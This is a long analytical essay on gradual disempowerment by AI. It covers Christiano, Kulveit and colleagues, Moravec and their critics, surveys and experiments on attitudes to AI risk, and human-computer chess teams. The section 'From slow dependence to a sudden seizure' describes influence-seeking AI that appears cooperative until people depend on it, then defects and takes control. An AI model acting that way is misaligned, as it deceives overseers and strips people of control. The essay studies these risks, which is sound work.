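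In year $t$ the program makes $t$ tenths of the decisions. Taking them all back gains $5t$ million pounds over five years and costs $t^2$ million pounds. The gain exceeds the cost when $5t > t^2$, which is true before year five.

| Year | Decisions made by the program | Gain from reversal over five years | Cost of reversal | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | £5m | £1m | +£4m |
| 2 | 20% | £10m | £4m | +£6m |
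| 3 | 30% | £15m | £9m | +£6m |
| 4 | 40% | £20m | £16m | +£4m |
| 5 | 50% | £25m | £25m | 0 |
| 6 | 60% | £30m | £36m | −£6m |
| 8 | 80% | £40m | £64m | −£24m |
| 10 | 100% | £50m | £100m | −£50m |

By year eight the program is costing the firm £8 million a year, and sensible managers still keep it. They can stop giving it new decisions, but taking back even a tenth of the decisions would cost £8 million and gain only £5 million. The program has done nothing to protect itself. The managers' mistake was in the first four years, when they didn't look for damage that didn't show in the sales figures.

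The result depends on the cost of reversal rising. If it stayed at £1 million per tenth, reversal would pay in every year. Managers who counted gains over ten years instead of five could turn back at any time before year ten. A firm can also keep the cost down by having some employees practise without the program, although a competitor that skips the practice will look cheaper in the meantime. The example assumes that the firm itself pays for the damage. If its customers and employees bore the damage instead, the firm would have no financial reason to turn back even in year one.

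A gradual loss of control can be better than a sudden one because people have years in which they can easily undo it. They would have no such period in Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", where a machine behaves well until nobody can stop it. But in a revolt, people would at least know that something was wrong.

### Getting what we can measure

The invented firm got into trouble because sales are easier to measure than loyalty. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bases an account of how humans could lose control on this kind of gap. He thought the failure would probably not come from a malicious AI surprising its creators.

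Christiano expects machine learning, which is trial and error on an enormous scale, to make us much better at persuading people than at advising them. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is no use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because there is no quick way to check whether the advice helped.

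He expects the same thing to happen throughout society. Police forces lower the number of reported crimes, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and winning over regulators. Investors' shareholdings grow in value, while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. Later the system becomes too complex for them to understand, and they leave even the choice of measures to machines, whose work they judge by yet another measure.

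Christiano calls this gradual loss of control "going out with a whimper", and he doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and experts could reasonably argue about whether the machines' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

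Christiano's argument requires machine decisions only to look better, not to be better, as Kaczynski's did. This makes it easier to believe, since bad targets already distort organisations. One reply is that people have long lived with bad targets and have often replaced them. The argument therefore depends on AI widening the gap between targets and real goals faster than people can close it, which Christiano presents as plausible but does not demonstrate. AI might also make some things easier to measure. A program could interview ten thousand customers one year after a purchase and ask whether they regretted it, though this would help only if the firm wanted to know.

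### Moravec's market

People could lose out even if they never handed over a decision. In another passage that Joy quotes, Hans Moravec begins with South America ten million years ago, when the sea separated it from North America and most of its mammals were marsupials, which carry their young in pouches. When the isthmus of Panama rose, northern mammals with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems crossed over. Within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials.

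Moravec thinks that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, without attacking anyone. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving prices so high that people could not afford necessities. People who owned land or mines would gain from this at first, but people who live on wages would be hurt, particularly if robots also did their jobs.

Moravec saw some "breathing room" because markets are not completely free. A government could tax the robot industries and support people in style, perhaps for a long while. He expected that passing laws to keep these industries cooperative would be humanity's main job in the twenty-first century. He did not explain why a government would keep supporting people who no longer produced anything it needed.

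### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns of a slow loss of human influence over society as AI replaces human participation, with no revolt by machines. The paper points out that people influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also without trying, because no economy or state has ever been able to run without their work. This unintended influence is easy to overlook, since nobody has seen a society without it.

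In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If AI does her work more cheaply, she loses her wages, and the farmers lose a reason to grow coffee for her. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI might be able to do the new tasks as well. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to companies that didn't. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, leaving employers with less choice about using AI. In the mail-order firm, this would make it harder to take decisions back from the program, even before it had made them.

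States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. They built schools partly because they needed educated workers and soldiers. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. If the police and army were also largely automated, the government would have less to fear from protests or coups.

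The argument about culture is the most speculative. Ideas and customs have needed people to pass them on, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read texts could keep a harmful idea going without human followers. An early and fairly harmless example from Kulveit and colleagues is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the posts and articles became training material for later models. A few lines of text are enough to bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

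People might lose influence and still live well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In a worse outcome, people can't obtain food, energy or land, as Moravec feared.

When one institution fails people, another can often protect them. Governments regulate companies, and voters replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these same connections can also spread the damage. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. Remedies may also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could buy coffee again, but they would depend on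 a government that no longer needed them. Moravec's breathing room would last only as long as the government chose to provide it.

There is a good argument that people would lose a protection if states no longer needed their work and taxes, but that protection was never as reliable as the argument implies. Lords and slave owners needed the work of serfs and slaves and still treated them terribly. Being needed helps people only if they can withhold their work. States also support some people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, though pensioners vote and have children who work. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. However, Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway is little evidence of what would happen in a state that could do without both.

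### Society as a brake

Kaczynski and Moravec predict what will become of people from what machines will be able to do. Brown and Duguid (2001), replying to Joy in *Don't Count Society Out*, call this technological determinism, the belief that one can predict a society's future from its technology. They recount a history of confident predictions that failed.

In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would power homes and cars and do away with class, cities and nations. He described the remaining difficulties as details. He left out military interests, costs, protesters, regulators and the owners of coal and gas companies, all of which helped decide what became of nuclear power. Thomas Malthus calculated that by 2000 the population would have grown 256-fold and food production only nine-fold. The world's population grew about six-fold, partly because people who moved to cities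 wanted smaller families, and farming kept pace. In the 1990s many people expected the internet to free Americans from the office, but the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999.

Brown and Duguid's best example is genetically modified food. In the late 1990s, supporters and opponents alike thought nothing could stop it. Within a few years, protesters, regulators and shoppers had halted much of it. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, but dealing with contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions. They conclude that technology and society shape each other. Institutions are slow, which can be an advantage when speed is part of the danger, and people invent new ones when the old ones fail. Americans responded to the upheavals of the late nineteenth century with antitrust laws, trade unions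 and civil rights organisations.

Some of their reassurance is out of date. They thought computer scientists were almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old, and they cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts rated the chance that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. Their historical argument still stands because it does not depend on machines being stupid. But they count on regulators, courts and unions made up of people, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about institutions that no longer consist of people. Consumers can also refuse a bag of corn more easily than they can refuse the program that decides on their mortgage.

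In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses Kulveit and colleagues of determinism because the feedback they describe only makes matters worse and they expect hardly any effective resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and radicals who want to stop it. He also expects Europe, the United States and China to take different paths, which makes a worldwide, permanent loss of influence less likely. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a related complaint that writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) treat it as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions.

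Jedlička is right that people will not simply watch. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but they suppose that a government with enough AI could predict unrest and prevent it, which is a large assumption. Still, the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. His history of railways also supports Kulveit and colleagues, because it shows that early choices can be hard to reverse. American railways had more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to settle which one became standard. Once companies have built tracks and trains to one width, changing it is expensive even if another would be better. The mail-order firm has the same problem from year six.

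### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI will change the economy and society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, a code editor that uses one as a product, and individuals who build simple apps with the editor as early adopters. Methods can improve very fast while adoption remains slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and think that controlling AI will be a growing part of people's jobs.

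Narayanan and Kapoor's main opponents, the AI Futures Project, wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and then to become so capable that present arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that each of the opposing worldviews can seem almost tautological to the people who hold it.

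In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed such a system within ten years, the result would not be normal. The *AI 2027* camp gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor think a laboratory cannot produce it alone, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

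The joint essay also describes AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that can't work independently for long. Companies now run AI agents that work through long tasks by themselves, so the boundary between normal and abnormal looks less clear than it did in 2025.

This disagreement is mainly about speed, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require rapid change. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, people will have the advantage of more time to notice damage while it is still easy to undo. But a job controlling AI could be like the nurse's job in the hospital, where whether she controls anything depends on how much time she has, how much she knows and what happens to her when she disagrees. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects to the name on similar grounds. If AI could replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, "normal" would be the wrong word, even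 if the change happened smoothly.

Both camps say that today's AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. Such a rule would prevent the most reckless delegation, but it would do less to stop a thousand offices from each letting a program make one minor decision, since no single office would be handing over anything critical. The two camps also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and neither says how much delegation is too much.

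### From slow dependence to a sudden seizure

A slow loss of control may prepare the way for a sudden one. The second half of Christiano's essay is about "going out with a bang". Developers train AI by keeping whatever does well on their tests. A program that sought influence for itself would also do well on them, because good results would lead people to use it more. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such programs. He is somewhat reassured that training changes programs in small steps, because a program might come to do roughly what its developers want while it is still too unsophisticated to get better results by seeking influence. But if its grasp of the goal were still imperfect when it became more sophisticated, a little more influence-seeking might improve its results as much as a better grasp of the goal would.

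An influence-seeking program has good reason to be useful and look harmless as long as people could manage without it. That changes once people have automated so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, putting others in conditions their training had not covered. The programs that sought influence would then stop cooperating and try to secure their position in whatever came next. People could also lose control quietly, for example if generals gave an order and nothing happened.

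Bostrom describes a machine that waits until it is strong enough to win, but in Christiano's scenario it may be enough that people have become less able to cope without machines. A program would have had to break into a power grid to seize it in 2000, and engineers could have run parts of the grid by hand. A program that already runs the grid would only have to stop following instructions, and by then those engineers may have retired. Rodney Brooks expected no separate "us" for robots to take over from, but people could still create a separate group of machines by adopting useful systems one at a time.

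Dependence on AI could be dangerous even if no program sought influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Because no single AI system is to blame, much of the work of prevention has to happen outside the laboratory, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure the people it displaces can still meet their needs.

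Some readers thought that Christiano had replaced the robot takeover with something milder. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording encouraged this reading. A Vox journalist had taken the story to involve no robot armies, but Shulman pointed out that by then every effective army would be robotic, so AI would control military force. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year after people had lost the ability to steer events. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last in which anyone could have prevented the outcome.

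Shulman doubted that humans could keep only partial control for long. He thought people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who could no longer repair it would go on to lose nearly everything. He could also imagine the outcome varying by country, with AI systems ruling the United States and China while Japan's still obeyed the Japanese.

A slow decline gives people some warning, because automated systems will fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. Christiano worries that this won't be enough. Serious precautions are expensive, and governments may not pay for them until something has gone badly wrong. If engineers fix each small failure promptly, there may be no medium-sized failure to persuade governments to act. Jedlička thinks the sudden event might instead be a human revolt against AI, after years in which everything seemed to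 be going as Kulveit and colleagues predicted. A revolt would be most likely to succeed early, while the rebels could still keep essential services running without AI.

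## What surveys and experiments show about the story's effect on people

Many critics of the takeover scenario worry that people who expect robots to revolt will fear the wrong machines, support the wrong laws, and fail to notice when control passes slowly to programs that don't frighten anyone. Surveys can show how many people expect a takeover, but researchers need experiments to find out whether stories gave them the idea.

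### What the public expects

One of the most useful surveys is several years old, because it asked about takeover, dependence and merger separately. In 2019 Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, reported the answers of 1,078 people on a British online panel, weighted to represent the UK population. Everyone who had heard of AI saw eight short predictions in random order, including these three:

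| Prediction | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| We rely too much on machines, which replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| AI enhances our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

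Respondents rated concern and likelihood from 1 to 10. The percentages cover only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, so they leave out the many people who answered 4 to 7.

More people had heard of over-reliance than of a takeover, and more people worried about it and thought it likely. This counts against the view that the takeover story had crowded out slower dangers. Rodney Brooks's alternative, bodily merger, was the least familiar of the eight predictions.

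The wording of the predictions limits what these numbers can show. Cave and his co-authors call the first prediction "Uprising", but it doesn't describe a revolt, and a person could accept it while expecting computers to keep taking orders. The second combines unemployment with loneliness and dependence, which the researchers admit was an oversight. The third presents merging with machines as a loss of humanity. Respondents could not choose roughly the future Brooks predicted, in which people absorb machines and are glad of it.

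Cave and colleagues also asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots and just under 8 percent expressed anxiety, often in a single word such as "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction. Poorer and less educated respondents were less likely to have heard the takeover prediction (39 percent, compared with 47 percent of the rest). This surprised the researchers, because British tabloids often print pictures of the Terminator beside stories about AI. About 62 percent of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. When they explained why, many blamed companies, governments and scientists for never consulting the public.

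Other pollsters have asked about extinction. In 2016 the British Science Association found that 36 percent of the public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in a 2023 American survey, 47.9 percent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, but 57.2 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These add up to more than 100 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least one in twenty agreed with both. The two answers can be consistent, since people who control an AI could use it to kill everyone. It is also easy to agree with a gloomy statement that a pollster has already written. The American survey predates the wide use of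 AI agents, and opinion may have moved a good deal since.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of AI researchers, run by the group AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the survey, reports three versions of a question about extinction, of which each respondent saw only one.

| What would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean |
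|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could ruin humanity and can't be more probable than all of them together. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 20.5 percent for loss of control and 15.7 percent for advances in AI generally, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. If so, a vivid takeover story might raise estimates in the same way.

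Wording can change answers far more than this. In an experiment the survey team cites, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for other rare events. Researchers trained in statistics may be steadier, but a median of 5 percent is still only a rough indication of how worried they are, not a measurement of the danger.

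All three questions also combine extinction with disempowerment. Someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone and someone who expects people to lose their influence gradually could both answer 20 percent, so the survey can't show how many researchers believe in a takeover. A separate question about which traits some AI systems would have in 2043 comes closer to measuring that belief. Of eleven traits, "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent gave less than an even chance. 82 percent thought it likely or very likely that AI would find unexpected ways to achieve its goals. Asked about the next thirty years, 86 percent rated false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 73 percent said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

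Results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the first extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median. The organisers had changed the question by adding a condition that AI development continues "unimpeded" and by offering ranges instead of asking for a number. But people who attend an evening event about AI and extinction are also probably more worried than most to begin with.

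*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer expert survey, lists the slower dangers as separate risks. Its 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Even the top concern, weapons and cyberattacks, received only 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth when specialists rated severity. Evidently, not all experts who worry about dependence on AI think it would be catastrophic within five years.

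Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate experience of machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He found two clusters of beliefs, one that AI is a controllable tool that people can switch off, and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 35 percent agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AI, and 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

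Field suspects that many sceptics haven't heard the arguments. About 63 percent of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to Bostrom's idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation is weak (−0.23), and the causation could easily run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample included about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, who knew the vocabulary and were worried. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited replied.

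None of the nine statements Field asked experts to judge mentions humans merging with AI or slowly becoming dependent on it. One respondent raised slow dependence anyway, answering that the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it will come from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Field's two clusters may therefore partly reflect his choice of statements, since a person who thinks AI is a tool and also thinks society could lose control by using it had little chance to say so.

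### Killer robots and science fiction

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested critics' complaint that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots frightened the public with its name. In a survey experiment described on the blog Duck of Minerva, she randomly assigned half of 1,000 Americans a question about "autonomous weapons" and the other half one about "killer robots". The label made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40 percent of all respondents were strongly opposed.

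In a 2018 study, summarised on the website Good Authority, Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young tested the effect of science fiction itself. They asked 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so that they would have fictional robots in mind, and half answered it afterwards. The order had no significant effect overall, and neither did the "killer robots" label. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so if they had answered the film questions first. The two studies may be less independent than they look, because the second seems to reanalyse an earlier set of answers.

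Carpenter and Young conclude that Americans dislike autonomous weapons for good reasons of their own. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views. This is a convincing argument that the campaign's name didn't cause the dislike, but a weaker argument that Hollywood didn't. An American who has known about the Terminator since childhood learns nothing new from the words "killer robots", and an experiment that adds one more reminder can't show what people would think if they had never met the story.

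*From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, has the same difficulty. Obozintsev edited a New York Times article about software that reads emotions into four versions and randomly assigned them to 176 students. One version stressed social progress, one dangers, one both and one neither. The danger version did not make students more worried or afraid, or change their opinions of AI. The only effect was that students who read the version stressing both felt more hopeful and enthusiastic.

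That single effect may be a fluke. Obozintsev ran 36 tests, checking each frame, and the two in combination, on twelve outcomes. Even if the articles had no effect, one or two of those tests would be expected to reach statistical significance by chance. The danger version was also about insurers and employers spying on people's moods, not machines taking control, and she had no check that the students read it.

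The students were also asked what they thought of when they heard about AI. Most described a threat to humanity, whichever article they had read. Answers included "Robots taking over the world" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". They had just rated how worried and afraid they felt, which may have nudged them toward such answers, and they were mostly young white women at one university. Even so, they thought of the takeover story without being prompted by an article about insurance.

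Field ran a similar experiment with his experts. Some read Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, while others read a text by Stuart Russell, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, roughly 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have been detectable.

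Fiction can also make robots seem less strange. In an experiment by Markus Appel and his co-authors, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood humanoids more clearly afterward than people who watched a different film. In an American panel survey, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found that people who followed technology news were more likely to mention AI as social progress and also more likely to mention it as a Pandora's box. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't suggest that the audience learns only fear.

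### Extinction warnings and present harms

The critics' best-tested claim is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with an opening sentence or two. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts differed only in content.

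The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point in the two experiments that used a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the third, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

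One result favored the critics. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the effect. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably treat the evidence on this point as mixed and the distraction claim as unsupported.

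One possible weakness in the design is that people in the third experiment rated every statement about present harms, so the questions themselves would have reminded them of harms such as biased decisions. In the second experiment, each person rated only one statement of each kind. One borderline figure is weak evidence, but an experiment that asked people to name their own worries would be a harder test of distraction.

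The critics' claim also covers more than public concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a minister might worry about bias as much as before and still spend the budget on something else.

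Campaigners make almost the opposite complaint, that talking about extinction is a poor way to get people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is extinction. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a stake in the result, but their finding fits the higher ratings that Hoes and Gilardi's respondents gave to present harms.

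### Robots as an outgroup

Brooks objected to the assumption that humans and machines are two sides. Psychologists have studied whether people make that assumption without prompting, treating robots as an outgroup (a group they don't belong to).

People treat robots as outsiders to some extent. Abubshait, Weis and colleagues (2023) note in *Perceptual discrimination in the face perception of robots is attenuated* that people tend to see a group of robots as all alike, with the same abilities, much as they see human outsiders. Lack of practice at telling robots apart could explain this without any hostility. Team membership also matters, not only whether someone is a human or a robot. In earlier experiments described in *Our Robots, Our Team*, people favoured humans on their own team over humans on the other team, and showed a weaker preference for their own team's robots over the other team's.

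Autonomy makes machines seem more threatening. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) found that people saw autonomous robots as a threat to their safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. For *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 people, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Autonomy raised the perceived threat from AI more than sentience did, but it had no effect on which policies people supported.

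This gives some support to Johnson and Verdicchio's worry that people take "autonomous" to mean that a machine has a will of its own. But a reader who finds an autonomous system more threatening isn't necessarily confused, because a machine that acts without supervision can do more damage before anyone notices.

In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), researchers used videos to persuade some participants that robots could have conscious minds. Those participants saw robots as a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive, but not a greater threat to safety or jobs, and they expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff. A survey that reports only that people feel "threatened by robots" could therefore be measuring discomfort at humans seeming less special, rather than fear of harm or job loss.

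Thinking about robot workers may also bring people together. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) proposed that it makes differences of race and religion seem smaller, because humans seem alike when compared with machines. Their six studies, with 3,312 participants, supported the idea. If they are right, presenting humans and robots as opposing sides has a benefit that its critics overlook.

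Data from outside the laboratory show the opposite pattern. University of Alberta's *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020), a commentary by the researchers, reports that among 37 nations, those with the most working robots had grown more prejudiced and distrustful of foreigners over four decades. The researchers suggest that politicians blame immigrants for jobs lost to automation. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* summarises the difference by saying that people who picture a robot taking a person's job may feel solidarity, while people who experience automation as gradual unemployment with no obvious cause may turn on each other. The robot story at least directs blame at the real cause of the job losses, or closer to it.

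### Tested and untested claims

| Critics' claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The words "killer robots" frighten the public | Carpenter's wording test on Duck of Minerva; Young and Carpenter on Good Authority | Not supported |
| Reminders of science fiction turn people against autonomous weapons | Young and Carpenter on Good Authority | Supported only for heavy viewers |
| Alarming news articles make readers fear AI | Obozintsev | Not supported, in a small test about privacy |
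| Extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms | Hoes and Gilardi | No consistent support |
| Describing machines as autonomous makes them seem threatening | Złotowski and colleagues; Pauketat and colleagues | Supported |

Researchers have tested the effects of brief exposure to the story far more on the public than on decision-makers. Reynolds (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, collects examples of American defence officials talking about Terminators. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". Reynolds argues that such language can encourage an arms race and hide the duller ways AI is changing war, such as sorting data and suggesting targets. This is plausible, but quotations can't show whether Work would have wanted different weapons if he had never seen *The Terminator*.

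No experiment seems to have tested the effect of years of exposure to takeover films either, or the claim that matters most here, that a story about two opposing sides makes people worse at noticing a gradual loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi asked about bias, misinformation and jobs, which people can recognise as harms without thinking about who is in charge. A direct test would give some people a story about a robot revolt and others a story about something else. Both groups would then read about a hospital that gradually stops letting its nurses overrule a program, and say who makes the decisions at the end and whether anything has gone wrong.

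## Whether people combined with machines keep ahead of machines alone

In 2000, Rodney Brooks predicted that people would avoid a gradual loss of control because those who had joined themselves to machines would be "a step ahead" of pure robots. Researchers can test this by comparing scores on the same task for a person working alone, a machine working alone, and a human-AI team, in which the two produce one joint result. Brooks is right only if the team beats the machine. Many studies show only that the team beats the person, which is much easier.

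### Human-computer chess

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each man using a PC that ran the chess program of his choice. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that the programs guarded against tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3, because the machines removed his advantage in calculation. The match couldn't show whether a person adds anything to a computer, because no computer played alone.

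A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter with any mix of people and computers. Teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament using three computers, defeating teams of grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary club standard. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than chess talent or computing power.

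Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, later checked how well such teams had played. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a 2013 chess engine (a program that analyses positions and chooses moves) to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched the engine's moves. But when he ranked them by the average size of the mistakes, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. Most of the computers that did better than the teams came from one series of matches with more thinking time, so the comparison is a little unfair to the teams. Even so, the teams' lead may have been smaller than the tournament results suggest.

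People working with machines did not stay ahead of machines alone. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine came first and the best human-led team came third. The economist Tyler Cowen explains in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that human partners had rarely improved on a computer's evaluation of a position. They mostly decided which program to trust when two disagreed, and engines became so strong that asking a person no longer made sense. Engines built on different principles have since made that choice worthwhile again, but a program now makes it. One group of researchers combined up to ten systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero and training each for a different strategy. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

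People working with machines stayed ahead of machines alone for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use any software and think about a single move for days or weeks. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to win by doing more research than his opponents. In one game, a 2014 opening book and the engines of the time favoured castling, which won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards moved a rook instead and won, because he had spotted something too far ahead for the engines to detect.

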